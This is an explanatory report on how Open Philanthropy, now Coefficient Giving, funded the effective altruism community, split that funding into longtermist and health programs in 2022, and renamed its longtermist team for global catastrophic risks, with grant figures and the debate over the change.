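# Open Philanthropy's shift from growing the effective altruism community to building capacity on catastrophic risks

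## Who funded the effective altruism community before 2022

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization in San Francisco, has been the main funder of the effective altruism movement since about 2017. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Most of its money for the movement went through one small program, which paid for student groups, conferences, career advice and research institutes. The program was named after effective altruism until 2023, when Open Philanthropy renamed it "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Asya Bergal, who works on the team, wrote in March 2026 that it now focuses mostly on artificial intelligence.

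Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good with money and careers. In *EA Community Building*, a talk he gave as Open Philanthropy's program officer for the movement, Nick Beckstead (2017) traced it back to 2007 or 2009 and listed its standard causes as global development, animal welfare, transformative technologies and global catastrophic risks, especially AI. People in the movement arrive at these causes by asking how large a problem is and how much an extra dollar or year of work would help solve it, which can lead them to problems as different as the treatment of caged hens and the risks of software that nobody has written yet.

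Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual argument for it is that far more people may live in the future than are alive today, so an event that ended civilization would destroy much more than the lives lost at the time. A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of severe or irreversible harm to humanity as a whole, such as an engineered pandemic or uncontrolled AI. Open Philanthropy's page *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* sets the threshold at danger to billions of people. Someone can care about such risks without being a longtermist, since they threaten billions of people alive today. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

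Direct work is research, policy or engineering aimed at a problem itself. Capacity building means increasing the number of people who work on the problem and improving their skills and connections. A laboratory that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior does direct work, and a summer school that trains its future staff does capacity building.

### How Open Philanthropy gives money away

Before 2022, Open Philanthropy's grants came in practice from the fortune of one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. Its money still comes mainly from their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, an organization that recommends charities based on evidence of their results, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history it worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures",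 according to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), published by Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. Other donors came late. In its announcement of the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that its partnership with Tuna and Moskovitz had given over $4 billion so far, and that all other donors had contributed just over $100 million in 2024.

Open Philanthropy's staff "recommend" grants, and several legal entities pay them. Inside Philanthropy's *Open Philanthropy Project* lists Good Ventures, a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity and an "Action Fund". The program officer is the most important person to an applicant, and is someone who knows a field, looks for projects in it and investigates them before the organization commits money.

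Coefficient Giving first picks causes by their importance, how little money others give to them, and how much philanthropy can achieve there. Within each cause, staff then look for the most expected good per dollar. The organization acknowledges that formal estimates are less useful when nobody can observe the result, such as a lower chance of bioterrorism. In those cases, staff set intermediate goals, then compare projects by judgment and rank them. Community grants involve two such uncertain estimates, because the grantmaker has to guess how a student group will affect its members' careers and then how those careers will affect the risk.

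In June 2021 Open Philanthropy formally divided its work between two chief executives, a split that co-founder Holden Karnofsky described in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*. Alexander Berger took "Global Health and Wellbeing", which included health in poor countries, scientific research and farm animals. Karnofsky kept the longtermist side, which covered AI, biosecurity, and efforts to increase the number of people who want to safeguard the long-run future. Berger's side judged a grant by how much it added to health or wellbeing, measured for instance in years of life, and expected to recognize results within about ten years. The longtermist side judged a grant by how much it raised the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future. Karnofsky acknowledged that some key premises of that work might not become clear for decades.

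Each side has its own bar, the minimum expected good per dollar that a grant must offer to be funded. In a March 2022 post, Claire Zabel, who ran the community program after Beckstead, explained the longtermist bar in terms of the "last dollar". A grant clears the bar if it is expected to do more good per dollar than the last dollar spent from the longtermist budget. When more money arrives, the funder can support projects further down its list, the last dollar does less good, and the bar falls, so grants that once looked doubtful become worth making. Zabel thought something like this had happened in her own area by 2022.

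The two funding bars have no common unit. A project that does some good for the poor today and some for the distant future can fall short of both, because each side counts only its own share of the benefit. This mattered little for bed nets or vaccine research, which fall clearly on one side, but it mattered a good deal for the effective altruism movement, whose members worked on causes on both sides.

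### The community as the money found it

The movement already had its own institutions when Open Philanthropy arrived. Students ran local groups at universities, where they discussed the movement's ideas and their own careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supported local groups and ran the EA Global conferences. 80,000 Hours gave free career advice, on its website and in person, to "talented young people who want to use their careers for social impact" (Open Philanthropy 2017). Much of the debate took place on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, an older site about reasoning and AI. The movement's research institutes included the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which worked on the risks of advanced AI. Beckstead said the Oxford institute was technically part of the philosophy department, though many of its papers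 did not address the central questions of any established discipline.

One person could pass through several of these in a few years. Bergal describes Catherine, who found 80,000 Hours through an internet search before university, read an introductory book on effective altruism and then joined the Oxford student group, where friends argued with Catherine about AI safety. Catherine then did a summer research fellowship and a second one on AI governance, and by graduation was applying for a job at Open Philanthropy. No single organization planned this path, and a funder who wanted more people to follow it had to consider every step.

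### The first grants under Nick Beckstead

Beckstead built up the program part-time. His first large grants, in 2017, were $2.5 million to CEA in March (Open Philanthropy, 2017) and $1,125,000 to 80,000 Hours, which planned to hire staff, raise salaries and expand its marketing. The other early recipients on his list were the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills in workshops; SPARC and ESPR, two summer programs for gifted teenagers; and Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to commit part of their wealth to charity. He also counted AI and catastrophic-risk groups in the same portfolio, including the two institutes described above and the Future of Life Institute, because, he said, the networks and relationships of trust overlapped.

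In *CEA update, August 2017* (2017), the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) said it would pass on about half of its grant from Open Philanthropy, either through a scheme called EA Grants or to local groups. So from the start, a student organizer could depend on Open Philanthropy without having applied to it.

Beckstead described this first round as the easy part, in which a new funder looks for people whose work it already likes and pays for the projects they have ready. For the next round, he was considering fellowships for people who wanted to enter a relevant field, recruitment among undergraduates, and academic research on the movement's questions. He thought the movement needed talent more than money. He said that donors had become more plentiful and that people had put too much weight on "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. He wanted more people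 to do direct work instead, particularly in AI strategy, biosecurity and the US government.

Open Philanthropy was still cautious about becoming the only donor. It planned to set its next grant to 80,000 Hours at the smallest of three sums, one of which was the amount the group had raised from other donors in 2017. Open Philanthropy reported that the renewal was $510,000, less than half the first grant.

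The circle of funders and grantees was small, and some people had roles in both groups. Beckstead investigated the 2017 grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) while he was one of its trustees, as CEA disclosed in *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017). He also ran two of the EA Funds, through which smaller donors pooled their gifts. At his 2017 talk, a questioner asked how suspicious it was that people at EA organizations considered EA organizations a top cause. Beckstead answered that it was "not incredibly suspicious", since people who run organizations generally think that way, and that outsiders should judge the case on its merits or spot-check its weakest steps. The questioner replied that many of those who judged the merits also worked for such organizations or were close to them. Beckstead granted that nobody should believe the claim merely because insiders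 made it. That is fair up to a point, but outsiders in 2017 had little to check the claim against, since CEA staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's public account of the grant before it was published.

### Claire Zabel takes over

Zabel was a research analyst at GiveWell before she joined Open Philanthropy. She wrote in her own post that she took over from Beckstead in early 2019, but her staff page, Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*, lists her as running the team from 2018. A gradual handover around the turn of the year would explain the difference. When she stepped down, Berger (2024) wrote in *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team* that she had led the team for "over 5 years", which suggests she started at the end of 2018 or in the first weeks of 2019.

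The team grew slowly. Bastian Stern began working with Zabel, Eli Rose joined in 2020, and Bergal joined in 2021. Bergal at first split her time equally between the team and grants for technical AI safety. According to Zabel, the team committed about $60 million in 2021, up from about $17 million in 2019. She later considered it a mistake not to have hired more people, and sooner.

Open Philanthropy did not quite settle on a name for its work on growing the effective altruism community in these years. Zabel called her group the "Longtermist EA Movement-Building team". The annual review, *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* (Karnofsky and Berger, 2022), used "effective altruism community growth". Open Philanthropy's website files the CEA grant of March 2017 under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", a name that did not exist until six years after the grant.

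### A longtermist budget for a general movement

The program was an unusual part of the longtermist portfolio. The AI and biosecurity teams funded work on AI and biosecurity. Zabel wrote that her team, which drew on the same longtermist budget, did not try to make progress on longtermist priorities directly, but tried to enlarge and support the pool of people who might. Those people belonged to a movement that also cared about malaria and factory farming, and the institutions that reached them were open to everyone in it. Conferences sold tickets to animal advocates as well as AI researchers, and a student group might discuss deworming one evening and pandemics the next.

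Zabel acknowledged that her team sometimes funded projects with other aims because their value for building the movement justified the cost, and that the funder's motives in those cases could differ from those of the people doing the work. Among the grants of 2021, Karnofsky and Berger list continued support for CEA and the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research center, as well as major grants to Should We Studio and the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt for videos on effective altruism and related ideas. A viewer of such a video may well go on to work in global health, a career that longtermist grantmakers had no reason to count as a success even though their budget had paid to reach that viewer.

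It is harder to say when this one-sided accounting began. In 2017 Beckstead spoke of "empowering the effective altruism community" and said he hoped to see new talent in all of its standard causes, stressing AI and catastrophic risks. When Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CEA with £2 million in 2018, its grant page described the purpose more narrowly, as part of its work to expand and strengthen the group of people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks. The grantee and its general activities were the same as the year before. The later change of name therefore had a precedent at least five years earlier, and Beckstead's talk already showed a preference for catastrophic risks.

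The arrangement suited the movement while it lasted, because groups that served every cause could get money from a funder that mainly valued their contribution to longtermist work. It worked less well for projects that helped people give to health charities or start animal charities but led few of them to longtermist work. In February 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw many such projects, which did not fit the existing program but would meet the funding bar for health and wellbeing. It had already funded a few from its health and wellbeing side, including Founders Pledge, which had also been on Beckstead's list in 2017.

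### Names and dates from 2022 on

- February 22, 2022: Open Philanthropy, in *New Grantmaking Program* (2022), announced a second community program, for global health and wellbeing.
- July 2022: James Snowden was named to lead it, as Robinson (2022) reported in *Incoming Program Officer for Effective Altruism Community Growth (Global Health and Wellbeing)*; Basnak and Snowden use its present name, Effective Giving & Careers.
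- Autumn 2023: the longtermist side became "Global Catastrophic Risks" and Zabel's team "GCR Capacity Building", the names in Coefficient Giving (2023), in *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles*, a post of September 29.
- February 1, 2024: Berger announced that Zabel was stepping down and that Eli Rose would lead the team for the time being; Coefficient Giving's *Eli Rose* now lists him as its program director.
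- 2025: Zabel started a separate team to plan for transformative AI within a few years, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.
- November 18, 2025: Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, and its programs became funds that other donors can join.

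## The 2022 division of community funding into two programs

Until 2022, nearly every group that wanted Open Philanthropy's money to grow the effective altruism community had to convince Claire Zabel's small team. In February 2022, Open Philanthropy advertised for someone to start a second program, because Zabel's team judged grants "through the lens of longtermism" and many good projects in health and animal welfare did not fit that focus.

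The health and wellbeing side had already funded Founders Pledge and Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people found new charities, including charities for animals. Founders Pledge also raises money for longtermist charities, but Open Philanthropy noted that the donations Founders Pledge raised for health and wellbeing were enough to make the grant a strong one. So a project could qualify even if it worked on both sides, and Open Philanthropy counted only the work relevant to the side making the grant.

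### The terms

The new program officer would have at least $10 million to give away in the first year, and possibly much more later if there were enough good opportunities. Open Philanthropy said that the second program would not affect its funding for longtermist community projects, which it did not expect to reduce. The two programs would operate independently, but they could share the cost of a grant that had a strong case under both frameworks. When Open Philanthropy advertised jobs on Zabel's team that March, it repeated that the teams would "operate separately", though it saw "a good deal of synergy" between their goals.

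James Snowden got the job in July. He had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism and then spent more than five years at GiveWell, where he led the work on policy and advocacy. Robinson listed four things the program might fund: spreading effective altruism to more countries, encouraging donations to effective charities, incubating new charities, and helping people choose careers in health and wellbeing. The last three became the core of the program, while the first continued mainly as fundraising in new countries. The program's name also changed, from "Effective Altruism (Global Health and Wellbeing)" to "Effective Giving and Careers". Melanie Basnak took over running the program day to day in May 2024, with Snowden overseeing it and three other programs.

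### What Effective Giving and Careers paid for

*Updates on Open Philanthropy's Effective Giving & Careers Program* (Basnak and Snowden, 2025) reports that the program had recommended 37 grants worth $28 million by March 2025.

| Area | Amount | Share | Example of a grantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective giving | about $20 million | 71% | Giving What We Can |
| Talent | about $3.5 million | 13% | High Impact Professionals |
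| Charity incubation | about $3 million | 10% | Ambitious Impact |
| Research | about $1.5 million | 6% | Rethink Priorities |

"Effective giving" means raising money for highly effective charities. Giving What We Can, for instance, asks people to pledge 10% of their income. The program made its first grant in 2022 to Effektiv Spenden, which raises money in Germany. The program's staff thought others had neglected mainland Europe, and by 2025 they supported fundraising in eight European countries and had made a first grant in Asia.

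The careers money went to three advisory groups, one for doctors, one for mid-career professionals and one for a broader public, mostly students. Ambitious Impact, formerly Charity Entrepreneurship, launched 25 charities during its three-year grant, 21 of them in global health and development or in indirect work such as fundraising. A few later received money from GiveWell and similar funders. The only research grant went to Rethink Priorities, to subsidize its advice to other large donors and fund some research of its own choosing.

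The program judges a fundraising group by its return, which is the adjusted donations it raises per dollar it costs. Open Philanthropy marks down donations to charities that are less cost-effective than GiveWell's top charities, then subtracts what the donors would probably have given to good charities anyway. Suppose a group costs $100,000 and raises $1 million, half for a GiveWell top charity and half for charities that Open Philanthropy rates half as good. The first adjustment leaves $750,000. If the donors would have given 40% of that without the group, $450,000 remains, and the return is 4.5.

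The grantees raised about $180 million in 2023 and $250 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy valued this money at about $160 million after adjustment, or 37 cents for each dollar raised. It estimated the average return at about 6.

The second adjustment is the unreliable one. Open Philanthropy bases it on donor surveys, case studies of large gifts and a judgment about whether the group reaches people who would otherwise never have heard of effective giving. Donors who have just given to a charity may not know what else they would have done with the money. When the program compared 40 applications, it found that the groups also estimate this effect in very different ways (Basnak, 2025, *Reflecting on Our Recent Effective Giving RFP*).

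Open Philanthropy allows for some of this error by asking for a return of about 2 instead of just over 1. It argued that groups far removed from the final benefit tend to overrate themselves because they overlook the work that others must still do. It also argued that with a lower bar, a small mistake could turn a grant into a net loss. With an average estimated return of 6, the estimates could be three times the true values before the average grant fell to a return of 2.

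### Why one program bought donations and the other people

Basnak and Snowden gave two reasons for spending so much on fundraising. The first was that global health charities could put far more money to good use than they were receiving. An organization that already distributes bed nets, for example, can usually distribute more if it has the money. The second was that a funder could see fairly quickly whether a fundraising group worked.

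Zabel described the opposite shortage on the longtermist side. In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, she wrote that most longtermist projects lacked suitable people who shared their aims, while grantmakers had plenty of money still to allocate. An extra million dollars for AI safety research achieves little if no qualified person is free to do it. Her team therefore began to focus more on saving time than on saving money. She thought scholarships did less good per dollar than paying for career advisers at 80,000 Hours, but they took much less time from people already in the movement.

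The idea was several years old by then. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* recounts its author's 2015 argument that funding was growing faster than the number of interested people, especially for longtermist and community work, and would leave too few people to use the money.

Basnak and Snowden made the same comparison between the two programs, saying that money was a bigger constraint relative to talent in global health than in catastrophic risks. They did not dismiss careers, and the three advice groups had impressed them. The program may also have emphasized fundraising because donations are easy to count. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) lists among its open questions whether ease of evaluation has drawn the program too far toward donations and away from careers. Zabel had the same worry about measurable results in her own program in 2022.

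### How a conference looks to each program

Suppose a $1 million weekend conference is open to anyone interested in effective altruism. Some guests work on AI safety, some run animal charities, and many are students who are still undecided. A longtermist grantmaker asks how many guests will do useful work on catastrophic risks because they attended. A grantmaker at Effective Giving and Careers asks how much more they will give to effective charities, and how many will start or join one. A student who goes on to run a deworming program therefore adds a good deal to the second grantmaker's estimate but nothing to the first's. Both would ask the same questions about a student group, but the answers are harder to estimate because most members are years away from having a career or a salary to give from.

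Who pays for the conference depends on how it compares with each side's funding bar. If each bar is set at 1, a score of 1.5 means that, by that side's measure, the conference would do 1.5 times as much good as the last million dollars in that side's budget. The scores that follow are invented.

- **1.5 for longtermists, 0.7 for health.** The longtermist program pays for everything. The health program has little reason to contribute, since the conference will take place anyway.
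- **1.5 for longtermists, 1.2 for health.** Either program could justify the whole cost, and the co-funding rule allows them to share it.
- **0.6 for longtermists, 0.7 for health.** Neither program would pay alone. If the longtermists put in $450,000 and the health side $550,000, though, each would get more for its money than its bar requires.

It is unclear whether the 2022 rule covers the last case. Open Philanthropy reserved co-funding for grants with a strong case under both frameworks, and a score of 0.6 counts as strong only if each team compares its benefit with its own share of the cost. Two teams working independently would also have to notice the opportunity and agree on how to split the cost.

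In practice, the longtermist side seems to have paid for most general community work. Open Philanthropy listed "infrastructure" for people who put effective altruism into practice as the fifth area that Effective Giving and Careers might support, but said the program's funding had so far focused on fundraising, careers and new charities.

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), a group that studies which causes donors should prioritize, added up grants from all the main funders for 2021 to 2023. Longtermist work received $153 million and global health $3 million in a broad category that included general community building, events, student outreach, shared offices and similar spending. The real imbalance may be smaller, because Snowden's program began halfway through this period and CEARCH counted some money separately as "cross-cause". Even so, it seems unlikely that the health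 side could have paid for more than a small part of the movement's shared institutions.

Health causes still benefited somewhat from institutions that longtermists funded. In a discussion under the CEARCH report, a member of the EA Survey's team posted figures from the end of 2022 on people who had come to the movement through 80,000 Hours. Of these, 28.6% gave global poverty the highest rating, compared with 28.7% of all respondents.

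A former donor to 80,000 Hours doubted in the same discussion that this influence did much good for other causes. He had met people who left promising careers because 80,000 Hours had persuaded them that AI mattered more. The survey cannot settle that point because it records what people think of a cause, not whether they went on to work on it.

### Unequal budgets

Zabel's longtermist program was always much larger than Snowden's health program. By March 2022, Zabel's team had committed over $65 million for that year, while Snowden's program had $10 million for its first twelve months. The gap for 2023 is harder to measure. CEARCH found that the longtermist program's grants tripled in 2022, then fell in 2023 to twice their 2021 level. Doubling Zabel's figure for 2021 gives about $120 million, but CEARCH counted only $117 million from all funders of such work in 2023, so the two evidently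 counted differently. The health program's annual budget was still $10 million. CEARCH expected the longtermist side to have more money available in future also, because of "massive differences in willingness-to-pay" within Open Philanthropy.

By 2025 the smaller program had little money for new projects. Basnak and Snowden wrote that it was the largest funder of most of its grantees, and that most of them would probably have to shrink or close without it. They expected renewals to take up about 65% of the budget through 2028. That left an average of $3.5 million a year for new projects, and many of the new grantees would want renewals too. The staff had already found more than $10 million of promising work that they did not expect to be able to fund.

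Fundraising groups' own donors could help cover their costs, and the program generally paid no more than half the budget of established fundraising groups. Career groups had fewer sources of funding outside effective altruism. Meta Charity Funders and the EA Infrastructure Fund were more willing to back new projects but usually gave smaller sums for shorter periods. The Livelihood Impact Fund, an outside donor, partly funds some of the program's grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios*.

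Basnak and Snowden also reported that some people who worked on health or effective giving felt undervalued as the movement turned more of its attention to catastrophic risks. Some complained that bad press about the catastrophic-risk side was hurting their reputations. The program responded by supporting separate gatherings within the movement, including a yearly event for leaders of effective giving groups. Basnak and Snowden attributed the complaints to the movement's change of focus, not to the existence of two programs, though Open Philanthropy's spending was part of that change. They did not say how many people felt this way.

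When Open Philanthropy announced the second program, at least some readers expected it to unite the movement. Peter Wildeford commented the next day that he was pleased to see community building "intentionally broadened" beyond longtermism. He thought this would make the community much healthier, even for people who put longtermism first.

He was right that the funding as a whole became broader. Open Philanthropy added about $10 million a year for health and animals without planning to cut longtermist funding, and groups like High Impact Medicine gained a funder that shared their aims. But most of the new money went to organizations that raise donations from the public, and little went to the student groups and conferences where people in different causes meet. The longtermist program still paid for most of those groups and conferences, which was an obstacle for anyone who wanted them to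 give more weight to health.

### The health program in 2026

In March 2026, Coefficient Giving wrote that extra allocations and unspent money had given the program nearly three times as much to spend as in earlier years. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, put the increase at roughly $10 million to $30 million a year. Moore works for Giving What We Can, one of the program's grantees.

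The fundraising side continued to report high returns. Its grantees moved about $300 million in 2025, at an average return of 5 to 6. In early 2025, it awarded $1.57 million to 11 groups through its first open call, including a volunteer in Poland who raises money through Instagram campaigns and a partnership between High Impact Athletes and a fitness competition. The staff forecast an average return of 4.3 for these grants, and a year later estimated about 5, based on reports from ten of the groups.

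The careers area grew much faster. For its first open call there, the program planned to spend about $5 million and put the chance of getting more than 40 applications at 25%. It received 474 and awarded $13.1 million to 28 organizations, according to Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026). That amount is nearly four times what the program had spent on talent from its launch to March 2025. The staff estimated that each dollar would produce about $5,500 of social benefit, but called the figure early and uncertain. This estimate cannot be compared with the fundraising returns, which measure the dollars that reach good charities rather than what those charities achieve.

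The careers grants also made the 2022 division less clear. Thirteen of the 28 were cause-neutral, meaning they help people into useful careers across Coefficient Giving's priority areas. The most common kind of grant went to career advice and fellowship programs with ties to effective altruism, in countries such as Sweden, France and Poland. These programs resemble the general community work that had mostly depended on longtermist money, although staff judged them by how many career changes they could produce for the cost. Other Coefficient Giving funds reviewed some applications and expected to pay for up to 16 more groups. However, many of the strongest proposals came from outside the movement, and the program is funding a vaccine-training scheme at Johns Hopkins and a World Bank fellowship for government analysts.

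The original reason for concentrating on donations may be getting weaker too. In its *Request for Proposals* (2026), Coefficient Giving said it was preparing for billions of dollars in new philanthropic money, and invited people to set up global health and wellbeing funds that could each attract and spend $100 million or more from other donors. It wanted more people and organizations able to use such sums well, which is close to what Zabel had wanted for longtermist work in 2022. Still, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put Coefficient Giving's commitments to GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028, so the organization evidently expects that health programs can use a great deal more money.

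## Why the longtermist program was renamed for catastrophic risks

In autumn 2023, Open Philanthropy dropped the word "longtermism" from the name of the half of the organization responsible for AI, biosecurity and community building, and renamed it "Global Catastrophic Risks". Within that division, Zabel's team changed its name from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" to "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

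That October, Cotra, Hazell and colleagues answered questions in *AMA* (2023) from people thinking of applying for over 20 new jobs in the division. Tom Barnes asked why the name had changed and what this meant for strategy. Ajeya Cotra, who led the grantmaking on technical AI safety, replied that Open Philanthropy did not think people needed a "long-termist philosophical stance" to work on AI or biological risks. Staff had chosen the new name from a few contenders after a survey. She said it did not reflect "any sharp break" from how they had recently worked, and she did not think it implied any specific change of strategy. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the grantmaking on AI governance, added that "global catastrophic risks" was the division's original name, and linked to posts from 2015 and 2018 that used it.

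Cotra's reason explains why Open Philanthropy dropped the term "longtermism" but not why it dropped "effective altruism". Neither she nor Muehlhauser worked on the community team. Eli Rose, who represented that team in the session, did not answer the question about the name. Four months earlier, Zabel had made a fuller argument that covered both terms.

### Zabel's argument

Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, argued that neither effective altruism nor longtermism is a "crux" for working to save the world. A crux is a premise that someone could not give up without also giving up the conclusion. She wrote the piece in July 2022 as a memo for a retreat and published it, lightly edited, on June 2, 2023. She called it a hypothesis about how some longtermists could do more good by their own standards, and "not an official Open Phil position". It is still relevant to the renaming because she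 ran the team that changed its name, and Cotra later gave much the same reason.

Her argument has five steps:

1. Helping humanity through the arrival of transformative technologies, which may come soon, is probably the most important work anyone can do now.
2. Many people reached this work indirectly. They first took up effective altruism, some of them then became longtermists, and from there they came to existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects.
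3. Both sets of ideas put off some capable people. Effective altruism asks them to do good in a quantitative way, often for strangers they feel nothing for, and longtermism asks them to care about beings in the very distant future. Such people may nod along and then choose other work.
4. Nobody needs either set of ideas to want to stop a catastrophe that could soon kill them and their families.
5. Recruiters who mainly worry about existential risk should therefore talk more about that risk, and less about effective altruism and longtermism.

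Zabel's case depends heavily on the claim that a catastrophe could come soon. She acknowledged that it would have looked a lot weaker ten years earlier, when such risks seemed distant and people who prioritized them were more likely to do so out of concern for the far future. Since then, AI had advanced visibly, and more credible people had warned about it. COVID-19 had made engineered pandemics easier to imagine, and many respected institutions had handled it worse than people expected. When she published the memo in 2023, she added that AI progress now seemed to her a stronger consideration than all the others.

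Zabel had less evidence that the old ideas drove good people away, and wrote only that she sometimes saw hints of it. Instead, she offered a thought experiment in which her colleagues woke up without their memories and learned that existential risks might be imminent. She doubted they would choose effective altruism and longtermist philosophy as the main way to recruit help. This is a good test of whether they were using those ideas out of habit, but it cannot show that warning people directly about the risks would recruit as many of them. Zabel also supplied the best evidence against her view. A surprisingly large fraction of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come through effective altruism, and she knew relatively few full-time workers on AI and biosecurity who had joined because of warnings about the risks alone, though she thought this was less true by 2023. But recruiters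 had mostly used effective altruism's ideas until then, so the record could not show how well a different message would have worked.

She also felt it was "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism when the recruiter expected them to end up working on something much more specific. She thought, too, that a movement with many causes had trouble accommodating all its members. Someone who studies the suffering of wild animals wants to discuss insect sentience freely, while someone working on policy inside the US government needs to look respectable. Some people in global health and animal welfare felt that longtermists were damaging their reputations and taking over shared institutions such as the EA Global conferences.

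She proposed trying, for a few years, a "medium-sized reallocation" away from recruiting through effective altruism, and running more experiments with courses, events and organizations about existential risk or AI safety. She explicitly rejected the idea that everyone should stop recruiting for effective altruism as such. She was unsure about building rivals, such as an "Existential Risk Forum", to institutions that work best when everybody uses the same one.

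### Whether it was public relations

In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, Barnes (November 2023) guessed that public relations concerns explained almost all of the shift. He pointed out that other groups had also changed their labels. For example, Giving What We Can had named its new cause-area fund "Risk and Resilience", and the Longtermism Fund had become the "Emerging Challenges Fund".

Zabel replied that her reasons were mostly not about public relations, and cited the date of her memo, summer 2022, as evidence. The crypto exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor to the movement, collapsed that November. She said that people doing outreach were often already trying to interest others in catastrophic risks or AI, and had kept using less accurate terms out of habit. She had since moved substantially further toward "GCR" because she increasingly believed that transformative AI might arrive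 soon. Michael Townsend of Giving What We Can also denied that public relations had driven his group's change. He said arguments like Zabel's had persuaded the group to choose a category that donors could support for different reasons.

The date of the memo makes it unlikely that Zabel developed the argument in response to FTX, but it is weaker evidence about why the whole division changed its name a year later. She did consider reputation in the published version, writing that effective altruism's advantage over existential risk in public image had shrunk a lot over the past year and might be gone. A commenter on *We should say more than x-risk is high* called longtermism "bad marketing" and needlessly exclusionary, arguing that anyone who believed the risk from AI was high had reason enough to act. David Moss of Rethink Priorities, which studies public attitudes to the movement, told Barnes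 that he knew of no research that directly tested whether the new terms were better received.

### The case on present lives alone

The new name promises that someone who gives no special weight to future generations can still have good reason to support this work. Whether that is true depends on a short calculation:

cost per expected life saved = size of grant ÷ (people at risk × reduction in probability)

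Suppose a $10 million grant slightly reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive today. The figures below are illustrative.

| Reduction in the chance of the catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $125 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $1,250 |
| 1 in 4 million | 2,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $12,500 |

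A health charity that saves a life for $5,000 would save 2,000 people with the same money. The grant therefore matches the charity if it lowers the risk by 1 in 4 million, and does more good if it lowers the risk further, even counting only people alive today.

A longtermist would accept much smaller reductions in risk. If human extinction also prevented 1,000 future lives for each person alive today, and those lives counted equally, the break-even point would fall to about 1 in 4 billion. Longtermism therefore changes the decision only for grants that reduce the risk by between 1 in 4 billion and 1 in 4 million. Both donors would prefer a grant above that range to the health charity, and the health charity to a grant below it.

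In a 2026 job advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, Coefficient Giving expected its catastrophic-risk division to give away around $1 billion that year. To save as many people alive today as the health charity would with the same money, those grants would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 40,000.

The disagreement is mainly about whether grants can achieve reductions of this size, and less about what people owe to future generations. Barnes thought work on catastrophic risks probably did not beat direct help for people and animals alive today, because preventing an AI catastrophe seemed "pretty intractable" to him, though he had not done the numbers. Ian David Moss of the Effective Institutions Project replied that his group's rough estimates favored preventing catastrophes even over a ten-year horizon, if one accepted very wide uncertainty. He thought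 people preferred global health because well-known charity evaluators had looked for causes with highly developed evidence rather than high expected value. But his group's estimates did not yet include animal welfare, the comparison Barnes cared about most.

Observation probably can't settle this. A decade later, a grantmaker couldn't tell whether a grant had reduced the risk by 1 in 100,000 or by 1 in 10 million, although the first would make the grant a hundred times as good as the second.

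Leaving out future generations can also change which catastrophes matter. If only present lives count, a pandemic that killed 99% of humanity would be almost as bad as one that killed everyone. Barnes objected that for many longtermists the difference is huge if the survivors could rebuild. The commenter titotal thought disasters that leave survivors might be far more likely than extinction. Another commenter, Pablo, replied that a few thousand survivors would remain vulnerable for a long time, so such a disaster might still destroy humanity's prospects.

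In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt thought reducing catastrophic risk would easily be the better choice for people alive today, because advanced technology might make their lives over a thousand times better. But he found it plausible that, if one cared only about experiences fairly similar to present ones, speeding up AI would do more good than making it safer. So people who agree on the value of present lives can still disagree about AI policy.

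If the calculation does favor catastrophic risks, it causes a problem for the rest of Open Philanthropy, which kept its health work under a separate bar partly because the two sides valued different things. Barnes asked why effective altruists would still give to health or animal charities if catastrophic-risk work came out ahead even without longtermism. A commenter in *Should we spend a lot of time talking about longtermist philosophy?* credited Max Nadeau with a partial answer: people clearly don't need to be longtermists to support catastrophic-risk work, but longtermism is clearly important for how Open Philanthropy sets its relative priorities. A donor who isn't a longtermist may support some of this work and still need a view on longtermism to decide how much of a budget it deserves.

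### Objections about the people recruited

Several readers accepted that a direct warning could bring in more people but worried about what those people would do later. Jelle Donders argued that effective altruists will take existential risk seriously for as long as it is a top priority, whereas people recruited only to fight that risk have less reason to move on when priorities change. He expected a community built on the warning alone to compare causes less and become more dogmatic. Barnes argued that if it turned out that the work made sense only on longtermist grounds and that longtermism was false, impartial people should switch to helping the present generation, but recruits who had never learned to compare causes would keep doing the same work.

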